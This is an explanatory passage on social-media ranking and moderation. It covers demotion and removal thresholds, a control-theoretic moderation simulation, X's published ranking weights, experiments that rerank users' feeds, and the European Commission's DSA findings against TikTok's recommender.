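Demotion subtracts w · p from a post's ranking score. If w is 0.5, a post with an engagement score of 1.0 and a 60% risk still scores 0.7, which ranks it above a harmless post that scores 0.6. The 700 posts with a 5% risk each lose a little reach, although nearly all of them are acceptable. Demotion therefore makes many small mistakes and can leave the most engaging violations ranked highly, whereas removal makes fewer but more serious mistakes. Authors are also less likely to notice a demotion than a removal, and so less likely to appeal.

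*Control-Theoretic Content Moderation* (Tessa, Tardelli and colleagues, 2026) simulates a platform that can warn users, demote or remove posts, and ban accounts. The aim is to keep harm, activity and engagement near target values, and the loss is the sum of the squared deviations. Two of the moderators use methods from control engineering. One predicts the effects of each action, and the other (PID) reacts to the current deviation, its history and its trend.

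| Moderator | Loss, ordinary conditions | Loss, surge of harm |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.462 | 1.324 |
| Removal above a fixed threshold | 0.645 | 1.263 |
| Removal, threshold adapts to total harm | 0.589 | 1.267 |
| Action matched to each post's severity | 0.315 | 1.241 |
| Predictive controller | 0.080 | 0.908 |
| PID controller | 0.061 | 0.649 |

In ordinary conditions, a fixed removal threshold scored worse than no moderation, because each removal also made the author less active. The two controllers did better with milder measures, though they took more actions per run (71,566 and 55,516, against 40,882 for the fixed threshold). The comparison favours the controllers, because they were given the average effect of every action and were designed to meet the targets that determined the score. The simulation also assumes that a warning permanently makes a user's posts about 10% less harmful.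 If warnings wear off, much of the controllers' advantage could disappear.

### Higher thresholds since 2025

*Preserving Integrity in Online Social Networks* (2020) recommended that software err towards flagging too much and leave the final decision to reviewers. Meta moved the other way in January 2025, when Zuckerberg (2025) announced a return to "free expression" in *More Speech, Fewer Mistakes*. Truth on the Market (2025) quotes him as saying that the filters would need "much higher confidence" before taking content down, and that this was a trade-off. According to SiliconANGLE (2025), automated systems would concentrate on severe violations, and Meta would act on lesser ones only if users reported them. Platformer's *Meta just flipped the switch that prevents misinformation from spreading* adds that Meta was also ending most demotions of posts that its systems predicted might break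 the rules.

Meta could have demoted the doubtful posts it no longer removed, but it cut back on both demotion and removal. Relying on user reports also changes which posts get labels, since members of a group who all enjoy the same abuse have little reason to report it. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, warned in *More Transparency and Less Spin* (2025) that enforcement could stop in 97% of key areas, a forecast based on the announced rules rather than a measurement. Iyer (2025), in *To Evaluate Meta's Shift, Focus on the Product Changes, Not the Moderation*, expected the accompanying changes to ranking to matter more than either change to moderation.

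A threshold also works as intended only if the scores are calibrated, so that 90% of posts with a score of 0.9 violate the rules. If only 70% do, three in ten removals at that score are mistakes instead of one in ten. Language models now do some of this scoring, and *Safety-Flag* (2026) benchmarks how reliable and well calibrated they are as moderators. It cites a 2026 method for learning when a language model should pass a decision to a human.

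### Rights as limits on what the system may do

If wrongful removal is just another harm to be weighed, preventing enough views of harmful content elsewhere will always justify it. One can object that a platform owes each person freedom of expression and a fair hearing, whatever the total benefit of denying them. In Tessa's model, a ban is proportionate for posts with a severity of 0.8 or more, and banning someone for a post rated 0.5 adds a penalty of (0.8 − 0.5)² = 0.09. Tessa and colleagues deliberately chose a penalty over a strict limit, so that the moderator can act disproportionately when the other objectives gain enough. Someone who thinks nobody should lose an account over a minor offence would reject that choice.

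Designers can build such a right into a model by removing actions from those available in a given state. For example, the system might be unable to ban a user when severity is below 0.8, or to remove a post permanently until a human has looked at it. Legal duties can be encoded in the same way. The system then optimises over the remaining actions. This protects each person, whereas the usual limit in a constrained MDP applies only to the average.

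The details of the right matter a great deal. In the first example, banning any removal before review raises the loss for the fast post from 8 to 31. Allowing temporary removal, provided a human checks the post within five hours, lowers it to 3. Strict limits can also be impossible to satisfy at the same time. If every removal needs a human decision and there are too few reviewers, violating posts stay up, which can infringe the rights of the people they threaten. In the models, the number of reviewers is fixed, but a platform can hire more.

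Some parts of due process are hard to represent as states and actions. The state can record that a post's author received an explanation, but not whether it was a good one. Mistakes may also mostly affect one group. The digital-rights organisation EFF welcomed Meta's admission that automated flagging had caused errors, and pointed to reports that these included heavy censorship of LGBTQ+ content. A platform could set a maximum rate of wrongful removal for every group. To check whether it meets that limit, reviewers would have to examine a random sample of each group's removed posts, including those the software flagged with high confidence, because the ordinary log has labels only for posts that the system sent to reviewers.

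## Experiments on real feeds by independent researchers

Outside researchers can rarely run a platform's ranking system, but they can read any code the platform publishes and compare or change the feeds of volunteers. Much of this work concerns Twitter, renamed X in July 2023. According to Engadget's *X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say* (2026), X is the only major social network to have made parts of its recommendation code public.

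### Two posts and three sets of weights

Twitter first released its code on 31 March 2023. In *Twitter Showed Us Its Algorithm. What Does It Tell Us?* (Knight First Amendment Institute), Arvind Narayanan considers the most important part to be the scoring formula, which is the usual weighted sum of predicted responses. X published its working weights again on 13 August 2026 (Antipov, 2026, *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз*) and has changed some of them several times since.

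Suppose a user follows two accounts. One has posted an argument about immigration. The other, which belongs to a friend who follows the user back, has posted a holiday photo. The table gives invented probabilities of four actions for each post, along with the real weights of those actions at three dates.

| Action | Chance, argument | Chance, photo | Weight, 2023 | Weight, August 2026 | Weight, about December 2026 |
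|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 4% | 20% | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.708 |
| Reply | 5% | 1% | 13.5 | 5 (friend: 20) | 5 (friend: 20) |
| "Not interested" | 0.4% | 0.1% | −74 | −43.2 | −55.72 |
| Report | 0.02% | 0% | −369 | −234 | −234 |
| **Argument's score** | | | 0.325 | 0.050 | 0.009 |
| **Photo's score** | | | 0.161 | 0.257 | 0.286 |

The 2023 weights come from the *Engagement Weight Calculator* and Landian News' *Twitter Updates Recommendation Algorithm Weights Under Elon Musk's Leadership*. The 2026 weights come from JOPR's *A Like Is Worth 0.5* and Mick's *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, both outsiders' readings of the code made with AI help. The last column assumes the ordinary reply weight is still 5. The real formula has many more terms, including reposts, shares and time spent looking at a post.

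In 2023 the argument scored 0.04 × 0.5 + 0.05 × 13.5 − 0.004 × 74 − 0.0002 × 369 = 0.325, about twice as much as the photo. Nearly all the positive part came from replies, and the formula gives an angry reply the same credit as a friendly one. Under the August 2026 weights, the photo scores much higher than the argument. Without the extra weight on replies to friends, the photo would score 0.107, which is still higher than the argument's score.

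X added that extra weight to reduce "ragebait" (posts that provoke people into responding). Its former head of product, Nikita Bier, wrote in August that the reply prediction had been the largest cause of ragebait, and that the change had cut it by an order of magnitude (Engadget's *Study finds X algorithm prioritizes ragebait that disproportionately impacts Democrats* (2026) quotes the post). Bier described a 15-fold boost for friends' posts, but in the code JOPR examined, X adds 15 to a weight of 5, which quadruples it.

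Each of the August weights for reports and likes multiplies a predicted chance, so the report weight applies to the chance that this viewer will report the post. The formula doesn't include reports that other people have already made. The popular reading that one report cancels 468 likes (234 divided by 0.5) was therefore wrong. Reports are rare, so their weight has to be large to have any influence.

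X then adjusts the total. An author's second post in the list keeps 62.5% of its score, the third keeps 43.75%, and later ones approach a minimum of 25%. Posts from accounts that the user doesn't follow keep 75%. X can also move one little-seen post from a small account up to around 15th place, much as Google reserves slots for new videos.

Nobody can predict a feed from the weights alone. If the model put the chance of a report on the argument at 0.1% instead of 0.02%, the argument's 2023 score would drop to 0.03 and the photo would rank first. In 2023 Twitter didn't publish the trained models that make these predictions or the data behind them, because doing so would have violated users' privacy. It also withheld most of the code for detecting posts that break its content rules.

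Later releases have filled some of these gaps. In May 2026, X added a pipeline that outsiders can run (X, 2026), and the August release included filters as well as weights. X now labels posts that fish for replies and states that predicted replies to such posts don't count. But Mick found that the latest code still lacks the switch for this rule, so nobody outside X can tell whether it is already in effect.

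X also keeps changing the weights. It raised the penalty for a predicted "not interested" by 29% in four steps between August and about December. In October Elon Musk said that X was developing models to better predict viewing time and completed reading, according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Changes X Algorithm Again To Focus on Read Time* (2026). A study of X's feed therefore describes the version running at the time.

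### One user, two timelines

*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) audited Twitter's ranking with 806 American users in February 2023, a few weeks before the first code release. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets the algorithm would have shown each person, while covering the screen. At the same moment, the researchers fetched the ten most recent tweets from the accounts the person followed. Participants then rated all the tweets in random order, without being told which list each came from.

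Everyone rated both lists, so each person's ratings of one could be compared with their ratings of the other. The differences below are in standard deviations, a measure of how widely ratings vary. If the ratings followed a bell curve, a difference of 0.47 would put the average tweet from the algorithm above 68% of the chronological ones.

| Algorithmic list compared with chronological list | All tweets | Political tweets |
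|---|---|---|
| Anger expressed by the author | +0.47 | +0.75 |
| Anger felt by the reader | +0.27 | +0.37 |
| Reader wants to see tweets like this | +0.06 | −0.18 |

The algorithm's tweets also expressed more hostility towards the reader's political opponents (0.24). They left readers feeling worse about those opponents (−0.17), slightly better about their own side (0.08), and somewhat happier (0.12).

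The last row of the table shows that people liked the algorithm's choices slightly more overall but its political choices less, although Twitter's own tests had found that the algorithm made people spend more time on the site. The two-selves theory predicts this kind of gap. The gap is also hard to attribute to users' own choices, because the chronological list already reflected whom they had chosen to follow. But people follow accounts that the algorithm has shown them, so some of its influence is also present in the chronological list, and the audit may understate its total effect.

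Milli and colleagues then tried ranking tweets by what people said they wanted. They scored each of the roughly twenty tweets a person rated as 1 if the person wanted more like it, 0 if indifferent and −1 if not, and made a new list from the ten best. This list was less angry, less partisan and less hostile than the algorithm's. But almost all of the reduction came from dropping tweets by the other side and tweets that attacked the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side were about as common as in the algorithm's list, and the new list did not improve readers' feelings about either side any more than the algorithm's did.

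Ranking tweets by what people say they want could reduce anger and still leave them with a more one-sided feed. Breaking ties in favour of less hostile tweets largely avoided this, greatly reducing hostility without adding more content from the reader's own side. Both versions chose from only twenty tweets, half of which had been selected for engagement. A platform choosing from thousands might find civil posts from the other side that readers would welcome, but the audit could not measure how many there are.

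The sample was also younger and more Democratic than Twitter's users as a whole. 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026) reports on a more recent study in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, which found that X's algorithm prioritized engagement and served more ragebait to self-identified Democrats, for reasons that remain unclear. Bier was responding to this study when he wrote that X had since changed the reply weight.

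### Reordering hostile posts

An audit compares what two rankings select, but to learn how a ranking affects users, researchers have to change their feeds. A browser extension makes this possible without the platform's permission. The extension intercepts the posts that the platform sends, a separate model rescores them, and the browser displays them in the new order. *Reranking Social Media Feeds* (2024) explains how to build such an experiment and adds that an extension can also insert posts, rewrite their text or change the number of likes displayed.

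Piccardi and colleagues used this technique on X in *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2024), later published in *Science*. They used a language model to find eight kinds of antidemocratic or hostile partisan content, such as support for political violence. For about a week, the extension showed some of the 1,256 participants more of this content and others less.

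The outcome was affective polarisation, which is hostility towards the opposing party rather than disagreement with its ideas. Researchers usually measure it with a "feeling thermometer", on which people rate a group from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). Feelings towards the other party became about 2 degrees warmer when people saw hostile content less often, and about 2 degrees colder when they saw it more often. Likes and reposts did not change significantly.

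Feelings moved in opposite directions in the two groups, which is good evidence that the hostile posts were responsible. If interfering with the feed were enough to change feelings, both groups should have moved the same way. But a week of treatment can't show whether the effect would grow, level off or wear off as people got used to the new feed.

### Turning the algorithm off

Earlier experiments had suggested that ranking barely affects political attitudes. In 2020 academics working with Meta changed the feeds of Facebook and Instagram users in several ways. They put posts back in chronological order, removed reshared posts, and showed less from like-minded sources. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) summarises the results as robust null effects on polarisation and other political attitudes. The chronological-feed study looked for effects over a period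 of up to three months.

*The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) reports a 2023 experiment that randomly assigned nearly 5,000 active American users of X to the algorithmic or the chronological feed for seven weeks. People who moved from the chronological feed to the algorithmic one used X more and shifted towards conservative positions on some issues, including the war in Ukraine and the criminal investigations into Donald Trump. Moving from the algorithmic feed to the chronological one had no comparable effect. Neither change significantly affected affective polarisation or which party people identified with.

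They suggest that the algorithm led people to follow conservative activists, and that people kept following them after it was turned off. In an MDP, the list of followed accounts would be part of the state. Turning off the algorithm changes the policy but leaves the user in the state that the old policy produced. A null result from turning an algorithm off is therefore weak evidence that turning it on had no effect. This also applies to the Meta experiments, whose participants had used the ranked feed for years. The study doesn't show that X's system had learned to change opinions in order to get clicks, as the recommenders in the manipulation simulations did.

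Replacing an algorithm with a chronological feed changes many things at once. It may remove both hostile and friendly posts, so the effects on polarisation could cancel out. Piccardi and colleagues changed only how much hostile content people saw, which may be why they found an effect when studies of broader changes did not.

### Five rankers over six months

The Prosocial Ranking Challenge is the largest test so far of ranking methods that no platform currently offers. Stray and colleagues ran a competition for new methods, chose three entries and added two of their own. Their browser extension changed each participant's desktop versions of Facebook, Reddit and X simultaneously from September 2024 to February 2025, a period that included the US presidential election.

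| Ranker | What it did to the feed | Users |
|---|---|---|
| Control | Nothing | 2,729 |
| Uprank Bridging | Moved up posts showing compassion, curiosity or reasoning | 1,312 |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | The same, and moved down insults, identity attacks and moral outrage | 1,400 |
| Challenging Stereotypes | Replaced political posts with ones that contradict stereotypes of Democrats and Republicans | 1,391 |
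| Diverse Approval | Replaced political posts with ones predicted to interest both parties | 1,433 |
| Add News | Inserted news matched to the user's interests, up to 15% of the feed | 1,444 |

Taken together, the five rankers reduced an index of affective polarisation by 0.027 standard deviations. The gap between how warmly people rated their own party and the other one shrank by about 1.5 degrees. Americans' polarisation has been rising by about 0.6 degrees a year, so this is equivalent to reversing about two and a half years of the increase. Compared with how much people differ from each other, though, the change is very small. On a bell curve, it would move someone from the 50th percentile to the 49th.

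The result is also statistically fragile. Stray and colleagues tested ten main outcomes, and the polarisation index passed only the usual 5% threshold. If none of the ten had really changed, and they were independent, at least one would still pass about 40% of the time. In the result's favour, all five rankers moved polarisation in the same direction, and the thermometer result is close to that of Piccardi's experiment. Add News (−0.044) and the version of Uprank Bridging that also demoted toxic posts (−0.042) had significant effects individually.

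The rankers had no significant effect on well-being, empathy for the other party, support for partisan violence or news knowledge, which Add News was designed to improve.

Time spent fell by 0.37 minutes a day on Facebook and 0.20 on Reddit but rose by 0.32 on X. If X's own ranking were on the Pareto front for time spent and low polarisation, no change could have improved both, so Stray and colleagues conclude that some platforms may not be on that front. This is plausible but not quite proved, because the extension altered all three feeds at once and the study measured each person's polarisation overall, not separately for each platform. The drop in polarisation could have come from the changes to Facebook.

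The results look less favourable on a third objective, people's experiences on the platforms. A four-question index of these experiences over the previous two weeks fell by 0.038 standard deviations, a statistically stronger result than the one for polarisation. The largest declines came from Add News (−0.068) and Challenging Stereotypes (−0.064). Stray and colleagues suggest that negative news is upsetting, that people dislike having their preconceptions contradicted, and that these rankers may have pushed out posts from accounts people had chosen to follow. The ranker that only reordered posts, promoting constructive ones and demoting toxic ones, is the most promising of the five because it reduced polarisation without a significant loss on this index.

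A platform that optimised a weighted sum of watch time and survey scores for individual posts could not detect any of this, because its state contains what users click and perhaps what they like, but not what they think of people who vote differently. Questions about the past two weeks also come closer to measuring regret than a rating of a single post.

The thermometer also measures participants' feelings toward other people, many of whom may never have used these platforms, so it is the closest any of these experiments comes to measuring effects on non-users. Nobody asked participants' neighbours or relatives whether the participants treated them any better.

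### Everyone else's feed stays the same

In each of these experiments, a few thousand people saw a different feed while everyone else's stayed the same. Suppose a politician has a million followers and 500 of them are in the experiment. If the new ranking hides angry posts from those 500, the politician's audience for such posts falls by at most 0.05%, so the politician has no reason to write differently. If the platform adopted the ranking for everyone, the politician might well change tone or lose readers to someone who did.

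Stray and colleagues expect a full launch to reduce polarisation more than their experiment did, because creators would have a reason to be constructive, people who saw less hostile content would share less of it, and the change would reach phones, where people do most of their scrolling. They also argue that six months was long enough for users to adjust, since industry experience suggests this takes about three. This describes equilibrium only for individuals getting used to a new feed, not for millions of people writing for each other.

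Creators could also game the new ranking. If a classifier rewards compassion and personal stories, people who want reach will learn to write posts that sound compassionate. Some people already study X's published weights for this purpose. Mick follows each release with a list of what the algorithm rewards and penalizes, and X's new labels for posts that fish for replies suggest that some people have been tailoring their posts to the weights. A classifier that identified constructive posts well in 2024 might do so less well once writers had an incentive to fool it.

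Attrition also makes longer periods harder to study. Of the 17,095 people who installed the Prosocial Ranking Challenge's extension, 9,386 kept it for a week and completed a survey, and the last survey received 3,739 responses. Dropout did not differ between the groups, so it shouldn't have biased the comparison, but a study that lost people at this rate would have few left after several years.

### What platforms have learned from other signals

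Platforms can run much longer and larger tests than researchers who rely on volunteers with browser extensions, but they seldom publish the results. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) reports the conclusions of a one-day meeting of platform staff and academics and documents them as far as public evidence allowed.

They found strong evidence that ranking by engagement retains users, and that adding other signals can retain even more. Useful signals include estimates of an item's quality and surveys about individual items, which fits the results from Google, Kuaishou and Meta. When people do use controls such as a "not interested" button, their choices agree well with surveys and quality ratings, which supports X's practice of giving the button a large weight.

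Another useful signal is "diverse engagement", meaning approval from people who usually disagree. Suppose 50% of left-leaning viewers and 2% of right-leaning viewers like one post, while 20% of each group like another. If the groups are the same size, the first post ranks higher by average like rate, 26% to 20%. The second ranks higher by the geometric mean of the two rates, 20% to 10%, because that mean is low whenever either rate is low. The Diverse Approval ranker used a language model's predictions to favor posts with this kind of approval, since an extension has no access to data on how millions of other people responded.

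Cunningham and colleagues report that changes to ranking can affect how often people report specific experiences, such as harassment, but seldom shift broad attitudes like well-being or polarisation enough for a typical experiment to detect. The Prosocial Ranking Challenge fits this pattern. It found a clearer effect on recent experiences than on polarisation, and none on well-being. A null result on attitudes may therefore mean only that the experiment was too small or too short.

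Based on such findings, the Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Better Feeds* (2025) recommends that platforms disclose the inputs and weights of their ranking systems and the metrics they use to evaluate their product teams. It also recommends feeds designed around users' long-term interests, which minors would get by default. X has shown that publishing weights is feasible, but its releases don't reveal which results its engineers are rewarded for, and those results influence how the weights later change.

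*Better Feeds* also calls for long-term holdouts, in which a platform exempts a random group of users from changes to the feed for a year or more and publishes how they fare compared with everyone else. This would give outsiders evidence about effects that take more than six months to appear. It would not isolate how creators respond, because users in the holdout would still see posts by creators who had adapted to the new ranking. To measure that response, a platform would have to change the ranking for whole communities whose members mostly read one another's posts, and compare them with communities whose ranking it had not changed.

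## Regulators' demands on ranking: the European case against TikTok

Some of what outside researchers ask of platforms is already law in the European Union. The Digital Services Act (DSA), which governs online platforms, contains four duties that affect ranking:

- Article 27: explain in the terms and conditions which main parameters determine recommendations, and why some matter more than others.
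- Article 34: assess the service's systemic risks at least once a year, such as harm to users' mental well-being, and how the recommender contributes to them.
- Article 35: take reasonable, proportionate and effective measures against those risks.
- Article 38: offer at least one version of each recommender that works without profiling, which means automatically using personal data to evaluate things like a person's interests.

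Article 27 applies to most platforms. The other three apply only to services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, which the European Commission supervises.

The Commission opened formal proceedings against TikTok on 19 February 2024. They cover addictive design, the "rabbit hole effect" of the recommender and the protection of minors, according to *Commission makes preliminary finding that TikTok's addictive design breaches*, a summary by the law firm Slaughter and May. The Commission has since issued preliminary findings on all three. TikTok can contest them before any decision.

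### What the Commission found

The European Commission published its preliminary findings on addictive design on 6 February 2026. *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach* (2026) argues that infinite scroll, autoplay, notifications and personalised recommendations constantly "reward" users with something new, which fuels the urge to keep scrolling and shifts the brain into "autopilot mode". This state is much like the impulsive self in Kleinberg's model.

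The Commission also objects that TikTok's risk assessment disregarded signs of compulsive use, including how long minors spend on the app at night and how often people open it. Kuaishou trained its retention system to make people come back sooner, which rewards the kind of frequent use that the Commission treats as a warning sign. The Commission wants TikTok to disable infinite scroll over time, introduce effective screen-time breaks, including at night, and adapt its recommender.

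Findings on minors' accounts followed in July, and a third set, issued on 6 November 2026, concerns the For You feed. The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's 'For You' feed in breach* describes a feedback loop in which the feed recommends more of one type of content the more a user interacts with it. The Commission considers this harmful when the content is about sadness, isolation or body image, especially for minors and vulnerable adults.

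Martin (2026) reports in *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful 'rabbit holes'* that investigators deliberately chose videos that broke neither the law nor TikTok's rules, such as "what I eat in a day" clips. Officials said such videos could look harmless individually but did damage through repetition. A moderation threshold can't catch this harm because it applies to each post separately.

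The Brussels Times' *EU flags TikTok's algorithm for amplifying mental health and body image risks* (2026) lists the changes that the Commission wants in the feed:

- rely more on what users explicitly say they want
- stop using viewing time as a signal for recommendations
- make user controls easier to find and use
- test the algorithm regularly

Martin reports that the Commission drew on TikTok's internal documents and on a study of about 20,000 videos, for which it consulted mental-health specialists and system designers. The Commission keeps its testing methods secret so that platforms can't game them, so outsiders can't judge how often ordinary users meet such sequences. Dittmer (2026), in *Can EU Action Against TikTok Rabbit Holes Lead to Real Social Media*, cites Amnesty International research in which a child's account went from a few sad videos to a stream of depressive ones, some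 about suicidal thoughts, in under an hour. This shows that the loop can be fast, but not how common it is.

TikTok denies the February and November findings. *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that in February the company called the Commission's findings "categorically false and entirely meritless". In November, TikTok said that the Commission's statements were "fundamentally inaccurate" and that users have direct control over what they see.

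If the Commission confirms its view, it can impose a fine of up to 6% of worldwide annual turnover. TikTok's parent company, ByteDance, doesn't publish its revenue, but it reportedly hoped for as much as $186 billion in 2025, which would put the maximum fine at about $11 billion. In mid-November, TikTok had yet to formally reply to the latest findings. The Commission could order interim measures before a final decision if users face serious harm, as the Zentrum für Digitalrechte und Demokratie's *EU-Kommission entdeckt bei TikTok das Kaninchenloch* (2026) points out.

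In a briefing on the February findings, Slaughter and May asks what the Commission must prove before it can force a redesign. The duties concern risk, so the Commission probably doesn't have to show that the feed harmed a particular person. Requiring a specific change is harder to justify, because TikTok could argue that a milder one would work as well.

### Why published weights are not enough

Suppose a feed's published rule is that only viewing time counts. The system sets each theme's share of a session's videos equal to that theme's share of viewing time in the previous session. In the first session, 5% of the videos are sad. If a user watches sad videos for an average of 12 seconds and all others for 10, the ratio of sad videos to others grows by 20% per session.

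The table compares this feed with three variations. In the third row, tapping "not interested" halves the ratio once.

| Feed | First session | After 10 sessions | After 20 | After 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Updates after every session | 5% | 25% | 67% | 93% |
| Updates only after the first session | 5% | 6% | 6% | 6% |
| Updates every session; user taps "not interested" after 20 | 5% | 25% | 50% | 86% |
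| Updates every session; sad videos capped at 20% | 5% | 20% | 20% | 20% |

The first two feeds have identical weights, yet one ends up showing almost nothing but sad videos and the other hardly changes. This is because the state changes differently between sessions, which the weights don't describe. The user's tastes stay the same throughout, and the system doesn't need to plan ahead. A small difference in viewing time is enough to fill the feed with sad videos, even if the user lingers on them because they are upsetting.

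The third feed returns to its previous share of sad videos four sessions after the tap. Martin reports a similar complaint from officials, who said that "not interested" stops working after a while and refreshing the feed helps only briefly. The Commission attributes this to TikTok prioritizing viewing time over a user's choice to see less of something.

An auditor could discover the 93% without access to the code, by running test accounts through 30 sessions. One official said the Commission's testing "didn't really need access to the exact algorithm". Disclosure under Article 27 can still help, for example by revealing that a feed uses viewing time. But regular tests of what accounts receive over time are a better check on rabbit holes.

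### The demands in terms of the model

A screen-time break restricts the actions available to the system. For example, once the state records an hour of continuous viewing, the system can show only a pause. The Commission considers TikTok's current time-management tools ineffective partly because users can easily dismiss them. In the model, this means the next video is still an available action.

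A platform that optimises engagement will also adapt its ranking to the breaks. In the Fresh/Tired example with γ = 0.9, the feed shows only quality posts, because bait would leave the user Tired for the next one. If a break follows every tenth post and users always come back Fresh, bait in the tenth position no longer affects the next post. The best policy is then nine quality posts followed by one bait post. A regulator who checked only that the breaks occurred would not detect this change in ranking.

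A limit on repeated themes applies to a sequence of videos rather than to any single one, so the state has to record what the user has already seen. One method is to keep a running total that shrinks by 10% with each video and rises by 1 whenever the video is about weight loss. If the total is capped at 3, the feed can show up to three such videos in a row, and about one in four in the long run. Like the harm limit in the Fresh/Tired example, the cap protects everyone only if it applies to each user rather than to the average across users.

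TikTok already has "dispersion" models meant to break up series of similar videos. But its 2025 risk report doesn't disclose how much repetition they allow, according to Isola (2026) in *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?*. The report rates the remaining risk as medium, partly because of how many rule-breaking videos TikTok removed. Isola points out that dispersion applies to videos that stay up, so the number of removals doesn't show whether dispersion works.

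A holdout would give better evidence. Martin describes an internal TikTok review, first reported by Bloomberg, which found that the company had excluded a control group of about 10% of users from changes meant to prevent repeated exposure to harmful subjects. Comparing that group with other users could show what the changes achieved. But the group included a 16-year-old who took his own life in 2022 after viewing a stream of videos about sadness and suicide. His case can't establish whether the changes would have helped him, but it illustrates the ethical problem with holdouts, which leave some people without a safeguard.

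Dropping viewing time changes the reward, and also the state if the system uses viewing time to infer interests. In the example, the loop stops if the user expresses no explicit preference for sad videos. It continues at the same speed if the system learns from likes instead and the user likes sad videos 20% more often. The Zentrum für Digitalrechte und Demokratie notes that people sometimes like a video because they think its subject deserves attention, even though they don't want more videos like it.

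Explicit signals such as likes are also scarce. At the rate in Kuaishou's public dataset, a feed that relied on likes would get about one positive signal per 60 views and would take much longer to learn a new user's interests. Asking users directly what they want would help if they answered.

Removing profiling from a feed takes information about the user out of the state. The policy can still use a video's age, language and popularity, but not what this user has lingered on. Users in the same situation see the same feed, so the system can't build a rabbit hole around one person's behaviour. It also can't recognise someone who is especially vulnerable to weight-loss videos and show them fewer. A bare count of recent videos on a theme might not amount to profiling, but inferring that a user has an eating disorder surely would. Article 38 requires only that platforms offer a feed without profiling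 as an option, so a platform can still use personal data to protect people who use its main feed.

In the July findings on minors' accounts, the European Commission also said that TikTok should stop recommending minors' videos to other users through the For You feed. This would remove those videos from the set of actions without changing how the remaining videos are ranked.

In September the Commission proposed a KIDS Act. As Martin describes it, the act would prohibit platforms from relying solely on engagement signals to recommend content to children. If "solely" is read literally, a reward with 99% of its weight on viewing time and 1% on survey answers would comply.

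### Chronological defaults and American courts

In 2026, Australia moved towards making chronological feeds the default. A chronological rule fixes the policy, so the platform can optimise only which posts are eligible. On an app like TikTok, those would probably be posts from accounts the user follows, because a list of every new upload would be unwatchable.

A chronological feed favors accounts that post often. If a user follows one account that posts 20 times a day and another that posts once, the first fills about 95% of the feed, so everyone who wants attention has a reason to post more. Users can also switch back to the algorithmic feed. *Instagram is like a digital cigarette and box of chocolates* (Sataua, 2026) reports that Larry Magid, an online-safety advocate who advises Meta, tried a chronological Facebook feed, found it boring and returned to the algorithm. Experiments with chronological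 feeds also suggest that turning ranking off doesn't undo its earlier influence on whom people follow.

In the United States, changes to feeds are coming through lawsuits. On 6 August 2026 a New Mexico court ordered Meta to pay $567 million to address harms to young people, according to the Associated Press' *Court orders Instagram and Facebook's Meta to pay $567M* (2026). *Court orders Meta to pay an additional $567 million in New Mexico* (Moon, 2026) reports that the judge ruled Meta was a public nuisance and that the money will fund state programmes. This is in addition to a jury's earlier verdict of $375 million.

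The order also requires limits on teenagers' use and other youth-safety changes for five years, according to The Irish Times' *Meta ordered to pay $567 million over harm to children's wellbeing* (2026). Like a screen-time break, a limit on use can shorten a rabbit hole, but it doesn't by itself change which video comes next.

In a second case, which concerns ranking more directly, California, Colorado, Kentucky and New Jersey were in court in Oakland in late August, trying to prove that Meta had designed Instagram and Facebook to keep young users hooked. The features at issue included the recommendation systems, infinite scroll, autoplay and notifications. TikTok has settled a case in Alabama, but Commission officials told journalists that the settlement "does not go as deep" into the recommender as their own findings.

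### The free-expression objection

The videos in the November case are lawful, and some people who post about depression or body image are describing their own illness or recovery. If TikTok shows such videos less often, these people lose viewers, and a public authority will have chosen which subject is shown less. The DSA lists freedom of expression among the rights that platforms must consider when they assess risks.

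Platforms have a further argument under American law, because in Moody v. NetChoice (2024) the Supreme Court majority treated a platform's curation of its feed as protected expression. The majority left open whether this also applies to a feed that responds only to how users behave, which is roughly how the Commission describes TikTok's.

Commission officials reply that the case isn't about removing content. Creators could still post the same videos, and users could still search for them or follow whoever made them. Freedom of speech doesn't obviously include a right to have a video recommended to someone who has just been shown nine others on a subject they never asked for. Viewers also have an interest, and a feed that gives more weight to their stated wishes arguably serves it better.

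Edward Taelman, a lawyer quoted in Lexology's *TikTok to challenge categorically false DSA addictive design findings*, made a related complaint that the Commission was effectively telling TikTok to design a less "attractive" app. That is a fair description, but an attractive app can keep people using it for longer than they would choose on reflection, as in the two-selves model.

The reply works better for some demands than for others. A ban on using viewing time to rank videos is hard to call censorship because it applies equally to videos about football and grief. A cap on particular themes isn't neutral, and a classifier that mislabels recovery diaries as crash-diet videos will limit both. A platform could instead cap every theme unless the user explicitly asks for more, which would take a football fan a few taps. But a teenager with an eating disorder might also ask for more weight-loss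 videos, and the platform would have to decide whether to follow that stated preference.
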